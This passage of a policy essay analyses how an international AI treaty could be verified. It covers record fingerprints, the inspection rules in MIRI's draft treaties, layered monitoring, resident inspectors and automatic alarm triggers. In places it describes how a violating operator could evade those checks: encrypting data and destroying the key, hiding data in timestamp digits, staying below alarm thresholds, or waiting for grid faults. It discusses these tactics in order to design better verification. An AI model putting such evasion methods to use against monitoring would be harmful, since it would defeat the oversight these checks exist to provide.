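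Inspectors could recover IFF's messages because deleting a file often leaves its data in place until something overwrites it. A careful violator would encrypt everything in advance and destroy the key at the first warning. The key might be only 32 bytes long, but without it even petabytes of files would be unreadable, so disconnecting or copying the drives afterward would preserve nothing useful.

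If the records had no fingerprints elsewhere, the operator could also claim that they had never existed or had been deleted on schedule the day before. Lodged fingerprints would let inspectors show that a record for 14:00 on a particular Tuesday had existed and that the operator could no longer produce it. The fingerprint would work much like E.ON's seal, which showed that somebody had tampered with the door but didn't keep anyone out of the room.

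How strongly a gap points to a violation depends on how often innocent operators lose records. If p is the chance of guilt before inspectors find the gap, g is the chance that a guilty operator's records are missing, and i is the same chance for an innocent operator, then

chance of guilt after finding a gap = pg / (pg + (1 − p)i)

Suppose an operator has a 20 percent chance of being guilty, and 90 percent of guilty operators have gaps in their records. If 20 percent of innocent operators also had gaps, finding one would raise the chance of guilt to only 53 percent. If 1 percent did, the chance would rise to 96 percent. Reliable backups make gaps rarer among innocent operators, which protects those operators and makes a missing record much more incriminating.

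The operator could still destroy records that it had not yet fingerprinted, so the interval between fingerprints limits how much can disappear unnoticed. With hourly fingerprints, up to an hour's records could vanish, which is less than 0.2 percent of the total for a three-week training run like Beam's. An unregistered data center would have lodged no fingerprints, so its operator could delete everything without leaving a gap for inspectors to find.

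## Shorter notice, resident inspectors and continuous monitoring in AI proposals

The most detailed drafts of an AI treaty would get inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours, compared with up to 120 hours at an undeclared chemical site. Twenty-four hours is quick enough to find a large hidden cluster but much too slow to catch a training run that an operator can stop within minutes. Most proposals therefore add continuous monitoring, resident inspectors, or both.

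### Two drafts with a 24-hour limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has published two versions of a treaty, one accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the other titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their inspection rules differ mainly in who makes the decisions. Both require the inspected state to grant access within 24 hours of the call for an inspection. During that time, officials may watch the site and inspect the people and vehicles that leave it.

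| | Book version | Paper version |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of an inspection | Majority of the Executive Council | Consensus of the Executive Council |
| Who may inspect people and vehicles leaving | Officials from a party or from the treaty's inspectorate | Officials from a party |
| Limit on inspections in one country | 20 a year | 20 a year |
| Changing that limit | Majority vote | Consensus |

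The consensus rule is a serious weakness because it would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own data centers. The council in the paper version would start with those two members, and the article on inspections doesn't exclude the accused country from the vote. Consensus may be necessary to get both to sign, since under the majority rule in the book version, eight of the 15 council members could send inspectors into either country against its will.

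Neither article sets a deadline for the council's decision, so the 24 hours start only after a debate of unknown length. Under the chemical treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it within 12 hours.

An accuser who asks for an explanation first would lose more time. The paper version gives the accused 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. The chemical treaty allows ten days for clarification, but according to the draft's notes even five may be too long. With the 24 hours added, the accused would have about six days' warning, plus however long the council debates. The accuser can avoid this delay by requesting an inspection directly.

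A limit of 20 inspections a year could be too low, even though no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty. If each site counts separately, inspecting every site in the 23-site training run that Epoch AI considers feasible would exceed the limit. The limit also gives only modest protection against harassment, since the accused country could still lose 100 days a year to 20 five-day halts.

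Both versions let the accused and the accuser approve the inspectors from lists the parties keep in advance. The chemical treaty bars the accuser's nationals from the inspection team, but neither article does, so American experts could examine a Chinese cluster if China had accepted them.

### What an operator can do in 24 hours

The next table applies the earlier estimates to four violations, assuming the operator can send a full checkpoint in 11 minutes and load 100 racks a day.

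| Violation | What the operator can do in 24 hours | What inspectors find |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden run on a known cluster | Stop the run and send away about 130 copies of the checkpoint | Chips doing lawful work |
| Three eight-chip servers in an office | Drive them away | An empty room |
| A hidden cluster of 5,000 chips | Remove about 100 of 140 racks | 40 racks and a half-empty hall |
| A hidden cluster of 83,000 chips | Remove about 100 of 2,300 racks | Nearly everything |

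The three servers would break the MIRI limit of 16 top-end chips outside monitored facilities, and they fit in a van. Officials at the exits could stop the van only if they arrived before it left. The 24-hour rule works best for the largest hidden clusters, but those are also the ones that satellites and power records are most likely to reveal.

For registered clusters, MIRI relies on continuous verification rather than the 24-hour rule. The paper version of its proposal requires governments to accept resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and repeated runs of declared jobs at these sites. If these methods can't give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices must keep checking that they are off.

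Switching chips off removes the need to work out what they are computing, but it also stops every lawful use. It may still be the only option for now. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the review *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for verifying workloads aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean closing data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites.

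In the paper version, foreign inspectors might get less physical access to data centers with national security uses, and verification there would rely more on technical devices. This exception is politically realistic, but a government planning a violation would naturally choose such a site.

### Monitoring first, inspections second

Arms control offers some support for making monitoring the main tool. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to analyze 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. In treaties among many states, 47.4 percent of the mechanisms used inspectors from an institution, compared with 4.9 percent in treaties between two states, where the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They conclude that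 an AI treaty among many states needs its own inspectorate, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use inspections as a backup.

These percentages come from small numbers. They are consistent with 18 of 38 mechanisms in multilateral treaties and 3 of 61 in bilateral treaties, for a total of 99. More than half of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties didn't use institutional inspectors. The data cover what negotiators chose and don't measure which methods caught violations.

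The practical argument for monitoring is stronger. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or little more than two per facility. Between visits, it relies on over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. An AI inspectorate with thousands of data centers to watch would also need equipment to monitor them between visits.

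For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global network that would collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and information that companies volunteer. These data could show that a cluster exists and is busy, but would reveal little about what it is training. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) also recommends comparing several kinds of information. She judges that requiring a list of each data center's hardware would be hard in the short term, because no international body has the power to demand one.

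*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gets closer to the computing itself. It proposes six layers of verification for very large AI jobs.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Traces of what each chip did | Insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
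| Power meters and other sensors | A check on whether declared work explains the chips' activity | Analysis needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Accomplices may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence the operator doesn't control | Other countries can't easily check it |

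A full version of each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own, so that several together provide backup. If the layers fail independently, the chance that a violation escapes all of them is

chance of escape = m1 × m2 × … × mn

where each m is the chance that one layer misses it. Suppose each of the three layers in the lower half of the table had only a 50 percent chance of catching a violation. All three would miss it one time in eight, so together they would catch it 87.5 percent of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because a government that frightens its staff out of reporting a violation can also frighten them into lying in interviews.

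Those three layers need the least preparation. A state could probably get around the three technical ones until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. In the meantime, a whistleblower's report might arrive months into a run, or after it ends, and inspectors would still need records to confirm the report.

In the scheme proposed by Harack and colleagues, the operator and a rival government both check a data center's hardware. Inspectors work there intensively at first, then return only when the operator wants to change equipment, when the rival requests a challenge inspection, or for random checks. Between visits, cameras, acoustic detectors and other sensors monitor for tampering without detecting what the chips compute. Recorders on the network send fingerprints of the traffic to the rival government, and the operator can later match them with the data in a secure facility.

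With the evidence already outside the building, an inspection mainly has to establish whether anyone has altered the hardware or the recorders. Tampering with a well-sealed enclosure should leave marks that an operator can't repair in a day, so 24 hours' notice would do much less harm.

Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data center computing today, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. Inspectors might have to visit more often than "intermittent" suggests. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days. If a tenth of them had required new hardware, inspectors would have had to return almost every day, unless staff could replace parts on camera or from a sealed stock.

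Harack and colleagues warn that a determined operator could also smuggle information past the recorders by hiding it in the last digits of timestamps or in other numbers that look like noise. The sensors pose a risk to honest operators too, because power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a running model. Less detailed readings avoid this risk but reveal less about the job.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between checking that chips only run permitted models (inference) and checking that training stays within agreed limits. Checking inference could support a complete pause on training. Checking training is arguably harder but would let some of it continue. Lui cautions against relying only on inference checks.

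These measures could start sooner with equipment that fits existing data centers. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* outlines such a system for rival states, but the paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks engineers and policy experts to find its mistakes.

### Inspectors who stay at the site

Resident inspectors would cut access time to almost nothing and would need no new technology. For 13 years under the INF treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

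*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, August 2026) proposes much more access than inspectors had at Votkinsk, where they stayed outside the factory. Under its "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centers, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. AI systems would help them search the material.

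Choussat and Khoja argue that this would be cheap and quick to set up because companies already collect most of the data. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most chips, which keeps the task manageable:

largest possible number of suspicious jobs = chips at the site ÷ chips a forbidden run needs

If a forbidden run needs at least 5,000 chips, Meta's cluster of about 83,000 could hold no more than 16 such jobs at a time, which a few people could follow. Once an inspector had seen a forbidden run, the operator could not hide it by stopping it. The 16-job limit would not hold if the operator divided a run into many smaller jobs that occasionally exchange updates, so inspectors would also have to look for small jobs with related code or data.

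Staffing would cost more than the proposal suggests. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and the pay of senior engineers working on the most advanced AI at perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. A single post would cost $400,000 to $650,000 a year at inspectors' pay and $2.5 million to $15 million at engineers' pay. Governments could afford that for a few dozen sites, but finding the people might be difficult. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff in total. Not every inspector would need to be at that level, but someone on each team would have to be able to recognize a misleading description of a computing job.

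The bigger problem is that inspectors who can read a company's code and messages can pass its methods on to their own government. Choussat and Khoja accept this but reply that the secrets are already leaking. Employees change companies and publish research, rival governments can bribe or coerce insiders, and AI companies are vulnerable to cyberattack. Harack and colleagues give them some support, noting that no civilian AI data center is believed to be able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state.

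This is only a partial answer, because a resident inspector could lawfully read the whole collection every day, while a spy has to find the useful material and get it out without being caught, and may get only fragments. The exchange would also be uneven while one side was ahead. MIRI estimates that an American pause would give the nearest Chinese company about six months to catch up, so the United States would have more to lose. A binding limit on both sides' development would reduce the value of what each could learn, but neither government could be sure the limit would last.

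Narrower access would protect more of a company's secrets. Inspectors could see every job's size, duration and owner, and open the code only when those details didn't match the company's declaration. They would then need a right to see the code immediately, or the company could edit it while the two sides argued. MIRI suggests embedding auditors only in selected high-risk organizations, such as former AI research companies, which would also avoid exposing most companies' secrets.

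Resident inspectors can't see a laboratory that the government keeps secret. To find one, Choussat and Khoja would compare chip producers' sales records with the chips at visible projects, then use satellite images and electricity use to look for any that are unaccounted for. Whole-lab inspection would therefore depend on reliable records of chips, which would take time to build for chips that companies had already sold.

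### Inspections without an accuser

Political caution can delay an inspection before the notice period begins. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual readings should trigger some inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. Goldston and colleagues suggested something similar for enrichment plants.

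An automatic trigger would remove the accuser's hesitation and the council's debate, which might take weeks and give the suspect time to hear about it. It would also be less insulting to an innocent country, because nobody would have accused it. Possible triggers include a sudden drop in power that the job records don't explain, a missing fingerprint or a broken seal.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how sensitive the triggers should be, and the answer largely determines whether the idea works. The number of false alarms is

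false alarms a year = sites × checks a year × false alarm rate

Suppose a country has 500 registered data centers and the system checks each one daily. If one check in a thousand gave a false alarm, there would be about 183 false alarms a year, nine times the limit of 20 inspections in the MIRI drafts. Even with no real violations, the false alarm rate would have to be below about one in 9,100 to stay within that limit. There is no published false alarm rate for power readings, so nobody knows whether they could meet that standard.

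Requiring two signals to agree would greatly reduce false alarms if the signals were independent. If each had a daily false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, the same 500 sites would produce a joint false alarm about once every five years. But a single fault can affect many sites and several sensors at once. After the 2024 grid faults in Virginia, a simple power trigger would have sent inspectors to every data center involved. If the system ignored power drops during grid faults, an operator could wait for a fault before stopping a forbidden run.

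The host would also want to know what sets off an alarm, if only to check that a rival hadn't invented one. But an operator who knew the rules could keep its activity just below the threshold, or realize it had set off an alarm and start deleting files before anyone called. Keeping the exact thresholds secret while letting a neutral body audit them might be a reasonable compromise. A first alarm could also lead to a remote check of the records, with a visit only if the operator couldn't explain the reading. The operator would have to explain it quickly, and the records would have to be beyond its reach by then.

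### Common ground and current practice

American and Chinese researchers have found some common ground on verification in general. In a joint paper, Shih and colleagues from both countries propose turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and favor research that both sides can trust. They add that finding arrangements both governments would accept will also require discussions with officials and companies.

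Official talks are at an earlier stage. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to continue discussing AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would not give either side the right to enter a data center.

The closest thing to resident inspection exists inside American companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026 that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

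OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements could show how outsiders work inside an AI company every day, what they need to see and which secrets cause disputes. They are a much weaker test of inspection between rivals, because both are voluntary and the companies chose whom to admit. Even access between competitors in the same country has proved difficult. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Those models were already available to customers, whereas a treaty inspector would need to see work that the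 company had shown to nobody outside.
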